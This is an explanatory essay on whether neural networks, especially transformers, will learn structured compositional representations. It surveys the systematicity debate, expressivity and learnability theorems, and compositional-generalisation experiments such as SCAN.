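# Will deep learning systems learn the structured representations that tasks need within five to ten years?

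## What structured representations are, and why critics say neural networks lack them

Deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's systems for speech recognition, translation and conversation, trains neural networks on examples. These networks are made of connected layers of simple calculating units. Since the 1980s, some philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that they lack the structured representations that language and thought require. Structured representations are internal encodings that keep track of which parts are present separately from how those parts are arranged. Other researchers expect networks to learn these encodings from data, and some have predicted when this will happen.

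### What a network learns

A unit in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. An input layer receives the data (the brightness of pixels, say), hidden layers transform it, and an output layer produces a response such as a label. Training changes the weights. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, describe the usual method, backpropagation, as a long series of small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the network's error on its examples. The trained network maps inputs to outputs, and everything it encodes about an input along the way is in vectors, which are lists of numbers giving the activity of the units.

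Vectors represent similarity very well. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), give the example of a network that has learned nearly the same vector for Tuesday as for Thursday. The two words have nearly the same effects on the rest of the network, so what it learns about one day carries over to the other without a hand-written rule about weekdays.

The arrangement of words is harder to represent. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 0, 2), the vector for "chase" is (0, 3, 1) and the vector for "dogs" is (2, 1, 0). The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add its word vectors, which gives (3, 4, 3) for "cats chase dogs". "Dogs chase cats" has the same sum, because the order of addition doesn't matter. A later layer that receives only the sum therefore cannot recover which animal is chasing which. Real word vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the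 sum is still the same for both sentences.

One fix is to lay the three vectors end to end, which gives nine numbers and a different code for each sentence. But "cats" then occupies the first three places in one sentence and the last three in the other, and a plain network reads those places with separate weights. What it has learned about cats as chasers may not transfer to cats as the chased. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point with planets. The centre of mass of a solar system does not depend on the order in which the planets are listed, but a plain network that has learned the answer for one order may have to learn it again for another, and ten planets have 3,628,800 orders.

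A good encoding therefore has to distinguish the two sentences while keeping "cats" recognisably the same in both. Researchers call the missing operation binding, which means tying a part to its role, such as "cats" to "subject", so that it is not confused with the other parts. Battaglia and colleagues describe the ingredients of structured representations more generally as entities (a stone, a feather), relations between them ("heavier than") and rules that can apply to any entities and relations.

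### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the classic case against neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They were criticizing the connectionists, who proposed these networks as models of the human mind.

They began with two machines that both infer A from "A and B". One is a symbol machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The expression "A and B" literally contains "A", and the rule responds to the expression's form, so it works equally well for "C and D" or for much more complicated expressions. The other machine is a network in which a node for "A and B" excites a node for "A" through a connection. The first node's label has parts but the node itself has none, and swapping the labels would not change how the network runs. They argued that spreading each node over many units does not change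 this, because the units are not themselves meaningful parts.

A connectionist might treat roles as features and encode "John loves Mary" as the set {John-as-subject, loves, Mary-as-object}. Fodor and Pylyshyn applied this encoding to "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". The resulting set also fits "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because nothing in it ties Mary to the loving and Sally to the hating. Finer features such as "agent of a loving of Mary" would distinguish the two sentences, but the encoding would then need roughly as many basic features as the language has sentences.

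Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from the fact that any native speaker of English who can say "John loves the girl" can also say "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know only one of these sentences, since a person can learn any page of it without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of real speakers systematicity. If sentences consist of words and phrases, and if "John" and "the girl" are phrases of the same type, then anyone who masters one sentence has also mastered the other. They held that thought is systematic too, and were willing to bet that the same is true of animals. They thought it would be odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

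Systematicity depends on compositionality, the property that an expression's parts and the way they combine determine its meaning. "Girl" has to contribute about the same meaning to both sentences. Idioms are the exception, since knowing "kick" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket". Inference also depends on compositionality. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

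Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing in a network's architecture requires it to behave systematically, not that it cannot do so. A builder could always add a node for "b loves a" when there is one for "a loves b", but could equally well produce a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Minds do not have gaps of that sort, so a theory of mind must explain what mechanism prevents them, and the only such mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of was a symbol system.

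Later writers condensed this into a dilemma. *Systematicity redux* argues that a connectionist theory is inadequate if it cannot explain the systematicity of thought, and offers no alternative to a language of thought (an inner system of symbols) if it explains systematicity by implementing one. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves listed four options for connectionists. One was to treat connectionism as a theory of how brains implement symbol systems, which they did not object to in principle.

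In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected early on to how the critics described their opponents. They pointed to numerous attempts to put structured representations into neural networks and concluded that structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The best-known scheme, Smolensky's tensor product representation, multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding the results, which is enough to distinguish the two sentences about cats and dogs.

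The dilemma also loses much of its force outside psychology. A network that turns out to contain a symbol system offers little to a psychologist who wants a new theory of mind, but it would be a striking success for an engineer who trained it on raw text, because it would have learned what critics said it lacked. Critics can still ask for a mechanism, though, because something in the training has to push a network towards the grammar and away from the phrase book. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that learning from statistical regularities could do so, and that part of their argument is still open.

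### Marcus on the networks of 2018

Thirty years later, networks had many more layers and had transformed speech and image recognition, but Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought they still lacked structured representations. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) describes ten limits of the field. Some concern engineering and trust, for instance that networks are opaque and easy to fool, while others directly concern structure.

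One criticism concerns abstraction. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can work out at once whether she has one, or whether her best friend does. The definition contains a variable that anyone can fill. Marcus wrote that networks at the time had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition and worked best with thousands to billions of examples.

Critics also point to failures of transfer. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained a network to play Atari games from pixels, and a popular video credited it with realising that the best way to beat the brick-breaking game Breakout is to tunnel through the wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious tested a more efficient successor on slightly altered versions of the game. It failed when they changed the paddle's height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus inferred that such systems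 had never acquired the concept of a wall or a paddle, and had learned only responses that worked in familiar scenes.

Marcus argued that networks learn correlations among features that are "flat", as if in a list with every item on an equal footing, whereas sentences are hierarchical. In "the teenager who crossed the Atlantic set a record", the teenager set the record, although "the Atlantic" is right beside the verb. Marcus cited Lake and Baroni's experiments with SCAN, an artificial language of commands, in which networks did badly when the test required systematic recombination. He made a similar point about causation. A network can easily learn that taller children know more words, but it has no built-in way to represent that growing up causes both.

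In a small 1997 experiment, Marcus trained networks with a single hidden layer to output the same number they were given. The numbers were in binary, with one unit for each digit, and the training set contained only even numbers. The networks copied even numbers correctly, including some they had not seen, but failed on every odd one. Given 15, for example, they output 14. Adding hidden units or layers did not help.

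The unit for the last binary digit was off in every training example, so "always leave the last digit off" fitted the data exactly as well as "copy every digit". A person would assume that one rule covers all the digits, but the network had in effect learned a separate rule for each. Which solution it learned depended on its inductive bias, meaning whatever in its design or training leads it to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Designers can change that bias. Marcus noted that convolution, which applies the same filter at every position in an image, solves a related problem by letting a network recognize an object wherever it appears. But he objected that convolution fixes only one class of cases and that deep learning had no general solution.

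Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic components in what he called hybrid models. He granted that symbolic systems alone had often been brittle. Nearly all of his ten headings contain the words "thus far", so most of the list describes the networks of 2018, and individual items may not hold for newer ones. His conclusion that general intelligence requires a different kind of solution is a prediction, which is much harder to settle.

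### Models of the world

Lake and colleagues had already asked for more than grammatical structure. They contrasted two views of intelligence. In the first, learning means finding patterns that predict a label or a reward. In the second, it means building models of the world that can be used to explain what happened, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan.

They argued that people start building such models early in life. Infants have a simple intuitive physics, expecting objects to persist over time, to be solid and to hold together. Infants also have an intuitive psychology, treating other people as having goals and beliefs. A child who watches an expert play an unfamiliar video game can assume that the figure on the screen seeks rewards and avoids harm, and so work out which objects are good and which are bad without having touched the controls. Compositionality partly explains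 why people learn so quickly, because a learner that can build a new model from parts it already has may need only a few examples.

This widens the list of structures that a network would need from the subjects and objects of verbs to things, causes and purposes. Lake and colleagues wrote that future networks might have more of this structure built in or might learn it from earlier, related tasks. They left open whether infants are born with an intuitive understanding of physics or acquire it. They also restricted their claims to AI that takes human cognition as its guide, so a system that did the same tasks in a way unlike humans would not refute them.

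### The reply: structure in vectors

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Their award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, describes the symbolic tradition as one in which a symbol has no internal structure and gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols. Neural networks replace symbols with vectors, whose internal structure can capture many similarities between the things they represent. The three saw no reason why a system that computes with vectors could not also reason.

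Their main example of progress was attention, the central operation in the transformer, which is the network design behind modern language models. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each word instead of adding them all into one, and at each layer it updates each word's vector with information from the others. To update "chase", for example, the network computes a "query" vector for that word and a "key" vector for every word in the sentence. It multiplies the query with each key to score how well they match, scales the scores so that they add up to 1, and uses them as weights in an average of a third set of vectors, the "values". If "cats" has a weight of 0.9, the new vector for "chase" consists mostly of information about cats. Because the weights depend on the input, the network can route information differently for each sentence.

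Attention alone ignores word order because it treats the words as a set. Including each word's position in its vector fixes this, and Battaglia and colleagues mention the technique for networks of this general kind. The same learned weights then process "cats" wherever it appears, so the network can tell the two sentences apart without learning about cats twice, which was the objection to laying vectors end to end.

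In their lecture, Bengio and colleagues conceded a good deal to the critics. They wrote that current deep learning had fundamental deficiencies that "cannot be overcome by scaling alone". The large language model of the day was GPT-3, which had 175 billion adjustable weights. People can interpret new combinations of familiar concepts even when those combinations are extremely unlikely given their experience, and they asked how future networks might do the same. The lecture closes with an aim close to Marcus's: networks that break knowledge into pieces they can recombine, and that handle abstract variables, types and instances. Unlike Marcus, the three laureates wanted all of this to happen in vectors, with learning by gradual adjustment throughout. They argued that the goal is possible and listed promising steps, but did not establish that training will find such solutions.

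### Structure in the architecture

Battaglia and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed building in the assumption that the world consists of entities and relations, and letting the network learn what they do. They rejected the "false choice" between engineering structure by hand and learning everything from data.

Their design, the graph network, works on a graph, which is a set of nodes (the entities) joined by edges (the relations). Their running example is a set of balls joined by springs. For each spring, a learned function computes something like the force from the states of the two balls at its ends. The network adds up the forces on each ball, and a second learned function uses the total to update that ball's position and speed. Without the optional extras, the new state of ball *i* is

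x′ᵢ = f(xᵢ, Σⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

where *g* is the function for springs, *f* is the function for balls, and the sum runs over the balls connected to ball *i*. The order of the balls makes no difference to a sum, which was a nuisance with "cats chase dogs" and is exactly right here. Since the same *g* serves every spring, one scene with four fully connected balls supplies twelve training examples of an interaction, and the trained network can run on a scene with more balls than it has ever met.

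Graph networks assume that somebody has supplied the graph. That is easy for molecules and road networks, but for a photograph or a page of text, the system has to infer the entities. The simplest way to handle relations is then to connect every entity to every other, which takes computation that grows with the square of the number of entities. Battaglia and colleagues left the discovery of sparser structure to future work. They also observed that self-attention fits their scheme, as a graph network that connects every word to every other. If so, the transformer, the most successful design in the field, already has a loose relational bias and combines built-in structure with learned structure.

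### Three readings and two periods

"Networks will learn the structured representations that tasks need" can mean at least three things. The behavioural reading is that networks will do the tasks, which includes handling new combinations, longer problems and altered games. The representational reading is that they will do so using structured internal encodings. The unaided reading is that they will also do so without symbolic parts supplied by people, such as a planner, a rule system or a proof checker.

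A system can satisfy one of these readings and fail another. A network that has stored enough special cases might pass every test anyone thinks of, which would satisfy the behavioural reading but not the representational one. A network might also contain a clean encoding of who chased whom and not use it when it answers. A language model that hands its logic to a rule system written by programmers may do the task perfectly, but that doesn't show that the model meets the unaided reading. Graph networks are a borderline case, since they learn their functions but a person may have drawn the graph.

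The disputants care about different readings. Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about the representational one. They required that the structure of the symbols actually cause the behaviour, so even a phrase book that never failed would not have satisfied them. Marcus mostly cites failures of behaviour, but he mainly opposes the unaided reading, since his remedy is a hybrid system, and a hybrid that worked would support his view. Lake and colleagues want the machine to contain models of the world and do not much mind where those models come from. Bengio and colleagues hope for all three. Battaglia and colleagues want the behaviour and the structured encodings, and see little merit in doing without help from the designer.

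The phrase "within five to ten years" also needs a starting date. Forecasts made between 2018 and 2021 with that horizon fall due between 2023 and 2031. By the end of December 2026, the five-year deadlines have all been reached, while the earliest ten-year deadline is in 2028. The same question asked in December 2026 covers 2031 to 2036. An ability that networks gained in 2024 can make a 2019 forecast come true, but someone forecasting in December 2026 has to take that ability as given and consider what networks still cannot do.

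## Theorems about what networks can express and what they can learn

Mathematicians can ask three separate questions about whether networks will learn structured representations. Does any setting of the weights do the task? Will training find such a setting? Will the trained network give correct outputs on inputs unlike its training data? The answers can differ. In Marcus's copying experiment, suitable weights existed, but training found others that worked only for even numbers.

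A proof that no weights can do a task is a very strong result, because it means no amount of data will help. Proving that suitable weights exist is a much weaker result, because mathematicians can often construct by hand a solution that training never reaches.

### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

A transformer processes all the words of its input in parallel, one layer after another, and its designer fixes the number of layers in advance. An input ten times as long therefore gets more computation within each layer but no more layers, so a calculation whose steps depend on one another has to fit into the same small number of layers.

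Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are loop-free arrangements of gates that each output 0 or 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. The most important class of problems is TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using NOT, AND, OR and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the input length n (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ).

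A transformer fits into this class because each layer does arithmetic on vectors and takes weighted averages over the *n* positions, and a small circuit of constant depth can do both. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of constant depth. This argument applies to networks that store each number with about log *n* bits. With a fixed number of bits, the network is even weaker, and a circuit can simulate it without majority gates.

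Suppose five cups stand in a row and a list of *n* instructions rearranges them. A person could find the final order by keeping the current order in mind and updating it *n* times. This problem is among the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no transformer of fixed depth that answers immediately can solve this problem for lists of every length, though it might well manage lists of twenty instructions.

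Nearly everyone in the field believes the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Theorists have not even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

### What written steps add

A language model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. If it writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, each new step needs only the previous line and the next instruction. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains the gain by counting operations that have to happen in sequence. The paper gives a limit set by the network's depth when it answers at once, and a limit of T when it writes T steps.

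Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power different numbers of steps add.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can do | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | None for the limit; TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ to exclude the cup problem |
| About log n | Only problems that need about log n bits of memory (the class L) | None for the limit; L ≠ NL to exclude finding a path through a network of one-way streets |
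| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the cup problem, but nothing that takes much more than n² time | None for the ability; TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ for the claim that it is new |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (the class P) | None for the match with P; TC⁰ ≠ P for the claim that it is a gain |

In the table, NL is the class of problems that a machine allowed to guess can solve with about log *n* bits of memory. Later work tightened the bound in the second row by showing that a transformer with about log *n* steps can still solve only problems in TC⁰.

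The proof for the last two rows shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. The transformer has no tape, so each token it writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, the transformer uses attention to add up all the moves so far, which gives the current position. It then retrieves the symbol written the last time the machine was in that position. Merrill and Sabharwal had to idealise the attention and slightly generalise the way the network rescales its vectors, so the result applies to networks similar, but not identical, to the transformers that companies train.

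Transformers can solve more problems when they are allowed more chain-of-thought steps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that some problems can be solved with about n^1.01 steps but not with about *n*, and that the same holds at every higher level. Their proof needs no unproved assumption. It starts from a 1960s theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Applying that theorem directly to transformers shows only that t⁹ steps can solve more problems than *t* steps. To get the finer result, Le and colleagues padded inputs with meaningless symbols. If a small increase in steps added no solvable problems at one level, the padding argument would imply that it added none at the next level either, and so on up to t⁹, which contradicts the coarser result.

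These results support the behavioural and unaided readings of the claim, because the network writes the steps itself and no person supplies a rule system. They give less support to the representational reading. When a model tracks five cups by writing their order on every line, the structure is partly in the text, and the vectors may hold only what a single step requires. Writing the steps also takes computation. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for finding a path in a directed graph takes about n² steps for an input of n tokens, or a million steps for a thousand tokens, and they thought running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps was likely to be intractable in practice.

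### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Assumptions that almost everyone accepts can be false. From 1999, computer scientists based hundreds of results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* variables to true or false so that a list of conditions holds, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis was that this takes time exponential in *n*. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, run in time

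2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. The algorithms also work when the conditions involve any fixed number of variables, so they refute the strong version too. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that unconditional bounds matter more than ever.

No theorem in this section relied on either hypothesis, but some conclusions about chain of thought did and now need restating. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a computer can simulate *t* written steps in roughly t² time. A transformer that solved 3-SAT in *t* steps would therefore give an algorithm that takes about t² time, so under the hypothesis *t* had to be exponential in *n*. That conclusion is now false because a transformer can imitate the new algorithms. Brunner and colleagues recommend a weaker assumption from 1990, the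 Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. If it is true, the number of written steps must still exceed 2^(n^0.99) for large *n*, which is impractical for big puzzles of the hardest kind.

### Finding a grandfather in one layer

The circuit results concern very long inputs. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, a task closer to ordinary language that involves looking up one fact and using the answer to look up another.

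Imagine a prompt that gives the fathers of *n* people ("Jacob's father is Isaac"), then the fathers of *n* possible fathers ("Isaac's father is Abraham"), and then asks for Jacob's grandfather. Let *H* be the number of attention heads in a layer, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side. Let *d* be the length of the vector that each head produces, and *p* the number of bits in each number. Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer cannot answer every such question correctly if

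H(d + 1)p < n log n,

where the logarithm is to base two. If the left side falls short by *R* bits, the layer gives a wrong answer with probability at least R/(3n log n), provided that each man's father is a random choice from the *n* candidates.

For a layer with 8 heads, vectors of 64 numbers and 16 bits per number, the left side is 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits. For 1,024 people the right side is 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 bits, so *R* is 1,920 and the layer must be wrong at least 6.25% of the time. For 4,096 people the minimum rises to about 28%. For 512 people the right side is only 4,608 bits, so the theorem gives no minimum error rate.

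The proof counts how much information can reach Jacob's token. The token's query vector determines the attention weights, and it cannot yet contain "Isaac", because the same layer still has to find Isaac. The layer therefore has to summarise the whole list of grandfathers without knowing which entry matters. Each head delivers a weighted sum of *d* numbers and the total of the weights, at p bits per number, or (d + 1)p bits in all. Distinguishing all nⁿ possible lists takes n log n bits. If the heads together deliver fewer, at least two different lists produce the same summary. The two lists name different fathers for at least one person, and if that person is Isaac, the layer must be wrong for one of the lists.

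This theorem is about binding in the sense of the previous section, since the layer has to connect Jacob to Abraham through Isaac. It doesn't depend on any conjecture, but it covers only one layer. A second layer removes the obstacle, because the first can copy "Isaac" into Jacob's token and the second can use "Isaac" as its query. Writing out intermediate steps also works, because a model that has written "Jacob's father is Isaac" needs only one more lookup. For a long chain of lookups in a large domain, though, Peng and colleagues proved that the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)).

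They also showed that a transformer with any fixed number of layers needs only about log *n* bits of working memory. Unless L = NL, it therefore cannot solve certain basic logic problems or trace chains of permitted moves from a start to a goal. They described complexity results of this sort as "mere warnings", since they apply only to inputs above some unknown size.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, then removed the unproved assumption for deeper networks. In their task the prompt contains a series of functions to apply one after another, arranged so that the last one to apply comes first. Each position in a language model can attend only to earlier positions, so the information has to travel in an awkward direction. They proved that a network with *L* layers fails at a chain of *L* functions whenever

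Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

whereas L + 1 layers are enough for a very small network, and so is one layer with *L* written steps.

The theorem settles a question of principle, but the limits it sets are far beyond practical prompt lengths. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so for the small layer in the example above, with Hdp = 8,192, the prompt would need more than 10^1000 tokens before the formula ruled anything out. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect today's models, which have dozens of layers, to fail on a family tree of ordinary size, and if they do fail, the cause is probably something else.

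### Whether training finds the weights

Training is one likely place where networks fall short of what they can express. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, is a simple example. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can compute it, and Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers computed it reliably for all practical purposes. But *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) trained four-layer transformers on parity, and they failed even on their training examples. With strings of only eight digits and 65,536 examples, accuracy on the training sample was between 50% and 59%, hardly better than chance.

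A 2024 theory by Hahn and Rofin offers an explanation based on how many digits of an input would change the answer if flipped alone. For parity, every digit would, while for a majority vote among *n* digits the average is only about √n. When this count grows in proportion to *n*, the weights that solve the task lie in a narrow, isolated minimum of the error, which gradual adjustment is unlikely to find. The theory covers only yes-or-no functions of random binary strings, and it identifies some tasks as hard without guaranteeing that the others are easy.

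Altabaa and colleagues compared the outcomes of ordinary training on 19 tasks with the predictions of six theories of expressive power. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. For instance, classifying every task in TC⁰ as easy matched the training outcome on only 10 of the 19 tasks.

Their results on repeated lookup are especially relevant to the grandfather problem. In the simplest version, the network finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and returns the symbol that followed it. The small transformers learned this at every length tried. With two lookups in a row, they succeeded only on inputs of length eight, and with three they never succeeded, although all three versions are easy according to most of the theories. A larger training budget might change these results, but they still show that what a network can provably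 express can far exceed what it learns in training.

### When some combinations are enough

Generalising to new combinations is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematicity. A network that has seen some pairings of parts has to handle the pairings it hasn't seen. Infinitely many functions fit any training set, so guaranteeing that the network will do this requires further assumptions.

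Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, set out one list of sufficient conditions. They suppose that the data come from a process of the form

f(z₁, …, z_K) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Each φ turns the description of one part into that part, and *C* puts the parts together. In their main example the z's describe two coloured shapes, the φ's draw them and *C* lays one drawing over the other. If *C* is plain addition and there are two parts, it is easy to see why a few combinations can be enough. Let a and b be standard versions of the two parts. Then for any new pair,

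f(z₁, z₂) = f(z₁, b) + f(a, z₂) − f(a, b),

and every term on the right involves a standard version. A network that has learned those cases and also adds its parts has no freedom left on the new ones.

For other ways of combining parts, the theorem requires the model to have the same *C* as the real process. Every version of each part that appears in the test must also appear in training, with enough variety to reveal the part completely. If one shape always covers the left half of another, no model can learn what that half looks like. The model must also fit the training distribution perfectly, and the theorem has some technical conditions about smoothness and a known starting point.

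Wiedemer and colleagues trained networks to draw the two shapes from their descriptions. In the training pictures, one shape varied freely while the other stayed at a few standard settings. They scored the drawings with R², which is 1 for a perfect result and 0 for a model that always outputs the average picture. An ordinary network scored 0.95 on familiar combinations but −0.50 over all combinations, while a network with the overlay step built in scored 0.96 on familiar combinations and 0.95 over all of them. The second network's score over all combinations fell to 0.59 when parts of the background shape were always hidden in its training data. One variant broke the condition on variety and still scored 0.98, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

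The condition on *C* is the hardest to meet. A designer can often supply *C* for pictures, but Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that for language it is unknown and a network has to learn it. Their theorem therefore supports Battaglia and colleagues' programme of building in some structure more than it supports the unaided reading.

Without a built-in *C*, another theorem shows how limited generalisation can be. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. These approximate neural networks whose internal representations barely change in training, so that in effect only the final readout learns. The inputs already had cleanly separated parts. Even so, the models could only add up values attached to the parts and combinations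 that they had seen. For a new pair of items the output is always

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

Suppose that A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and that the model must decide whether two items match. It should give high scores to the new pairs A–C and D–F and low scores to A–F and D–C. But both pairs of scores have the same sum, f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), so the two high scores cannot both exceed the two low ones. The model therefore cannot infer A = C from A = B and B = C, whatever values f₁ and f₂ take. Kernel models can, however, infer A > C from A > B and B > C, because they can compare two items by adding the rank of one to minus the rank of the other.

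Lippl and Stachenfeld found failures even on tasks that addition can solve. A model may tie part of the answer to the exact pair it saw and so learn too little about each part separately, or it may rely on an accidental correlation in the training set. They confirmed that several kinds of deep vision network behave as the theory predicts on additive tasks. The proof does not cover networks that substantially change their representations as they learn, and Bengio and colleagues expected deep learning to form new representations.

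Large-scale experiments also show that coverage of the parts matters. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models on pictures with labelled attributes such as shape, size and colour. Nearly all the models were perfect on combinations they had seen in training, but none could handle attribute values missing from it. Accuracy on new combinations of familiar values mostly fell as the test pictures shared fewer attributes with the nearest training picture. Wiedemer's coverage conditions allow such combinations, so seeing every part was not enough for networks without a suitable *C*.

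### Which algorithms extend to longer inputs

Longer inputs pose a similar problem. Many rules fit examples up to length 30, but only some are right at length 300. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed the RASP-L conjecture to predict which rule a transformer will learn. RASP-L is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can easily carry out at any length. The conjecture is that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The researchers used it to change how problems were written out, and obtained strong length generalisation on addition and even on parity.

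*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved a version of this idea for an idealised learner that picks the least complex transformer that fits all inputs up to some length. As that length increases, the learner eventually settles on a solution that works at every length, provided that the task has a program in a related language called C-RASP. The main operation in C-RASP is counting how many earlier positions have some property. For instance, a program for checking brackets counts the opening and closing brackets so far, checks that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones, and requires equal totals at the end.

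The framework also excludes some tasks from the guarantee, such as checking whether the two halves of an input are identical. For any solution of the permitted kind, roughly log *N* bits of information about the first half, where *N* is its length, are enough to reconstruct everything the network computes in the second half, but checking whether the halves are identical needs roughly *N* bits.

This partly supplies the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. A learner's bias towards the simplest solution favours the grammar over the phrase book, because a phrase book has to grow with every new input length. No one has yet proved that ordinary training behaves like this idealised learner.

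Several papers extend the theory or expose its weaknesses. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a successor language, C*-RASP, whose guarantees also rest on an idealised learner. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) applies the approach to checking plans and finds that the guarantee depends on how the network encodes position. The network needs a code for each absolute position if the program uses relations between nearby positions, and otherwise needs no position codes.

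The word "eventually" is a serious weakness. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for C-RASP in general, no computable formula gives a training length that is certain to be enough. Such a formula would let us decide whether any two programs in the language accept the same inputs, which no algorithm can do. A computable bound exists for a restricted version of the language, which matches transformers with a fixed number of bits per number, but it is exponential in the size of the program. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) improves this to a polynomial bound when the training strings may be compressed, so that a thousand repetitions of "ab" count as a short string. In experiments, transformers often generalise from quite modest training lengths, so these worst-case results seem to be poor guides to typical tasks.

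Altabaa and colleagues tested this theory too. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 32 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 256, using 27 combinations of network size and position code. C-RASP did best of the seven theories, with 13 of 16 predictions correct. One error was to classify the single-lookup task as hard, because C-RASP can count but cannot look up an item by its content. Five of the 27 combinations solved that task at every length. C-RASP correctly classified checking brackets nested to any depth as easy, but only one training run of one combination succeeded at it. No position code worked for every task.

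The same researchers also gave the tasks to five large language models without letting them write intermediate steps. The models handled only the simplest tasks reliably. When OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) was allowed to reason in writing, it solved most of the tasks up to the longest inputs tried, with exceptions including binary addition. This is consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, although the theorem could not be used to predict that training would produce a model able to use the steps so well.

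Theorems of this kind can show that a particular architecture cannot do a particular task, but not when developers will find a way around the limit. The limit on fixed-depth transformers that answer immediately is permanent, and developers got around it by letting models write more before answering. Anyone forecasting in 2018 had to guess when that would happen and how well training would then work.

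## Experiments that train networks on artificial languages

Researchers can go beyond theorems about what a network could learn by training one and testing it. They usually start with a small artificial language and a few rules that give every sentence one correct answer. They train the network on part of the language, withhold chosen combinations of words, and then test it on sentences containing those combinations. If the network started with random weights, it has seen only the training sentences and cannot have memorised the answers to the withheld ones. If it answers those correctly, it must have learned something about the parts of the sentences.

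In these experiments, the test examples differ systematically from the training examples, whereas most tests in machine learning draw both from the same pool. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that a learner with no inductive bias should find this kind of generalisation difficult or impossible. The experiments therefore test whether a network's bias favours the intended rule.

### SCAN

The best-known language of this kind is SCAN. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) used it to test the networks then common in machine translation. Its grammar produces 20,910 commands from 13 English words, and the answer to each command is a sequence built from six actions.

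One command is "jump opposite left after walk around left". "After" reverses the order, so the walking comes first. "Around left" means turning left and then acting, four times, which gives LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK. "Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, which gives LTURN LTURN JUMP. The complete answer has eleven actions. The rules contain variables, so "x twice" means "do x, then do x" whatever x is.

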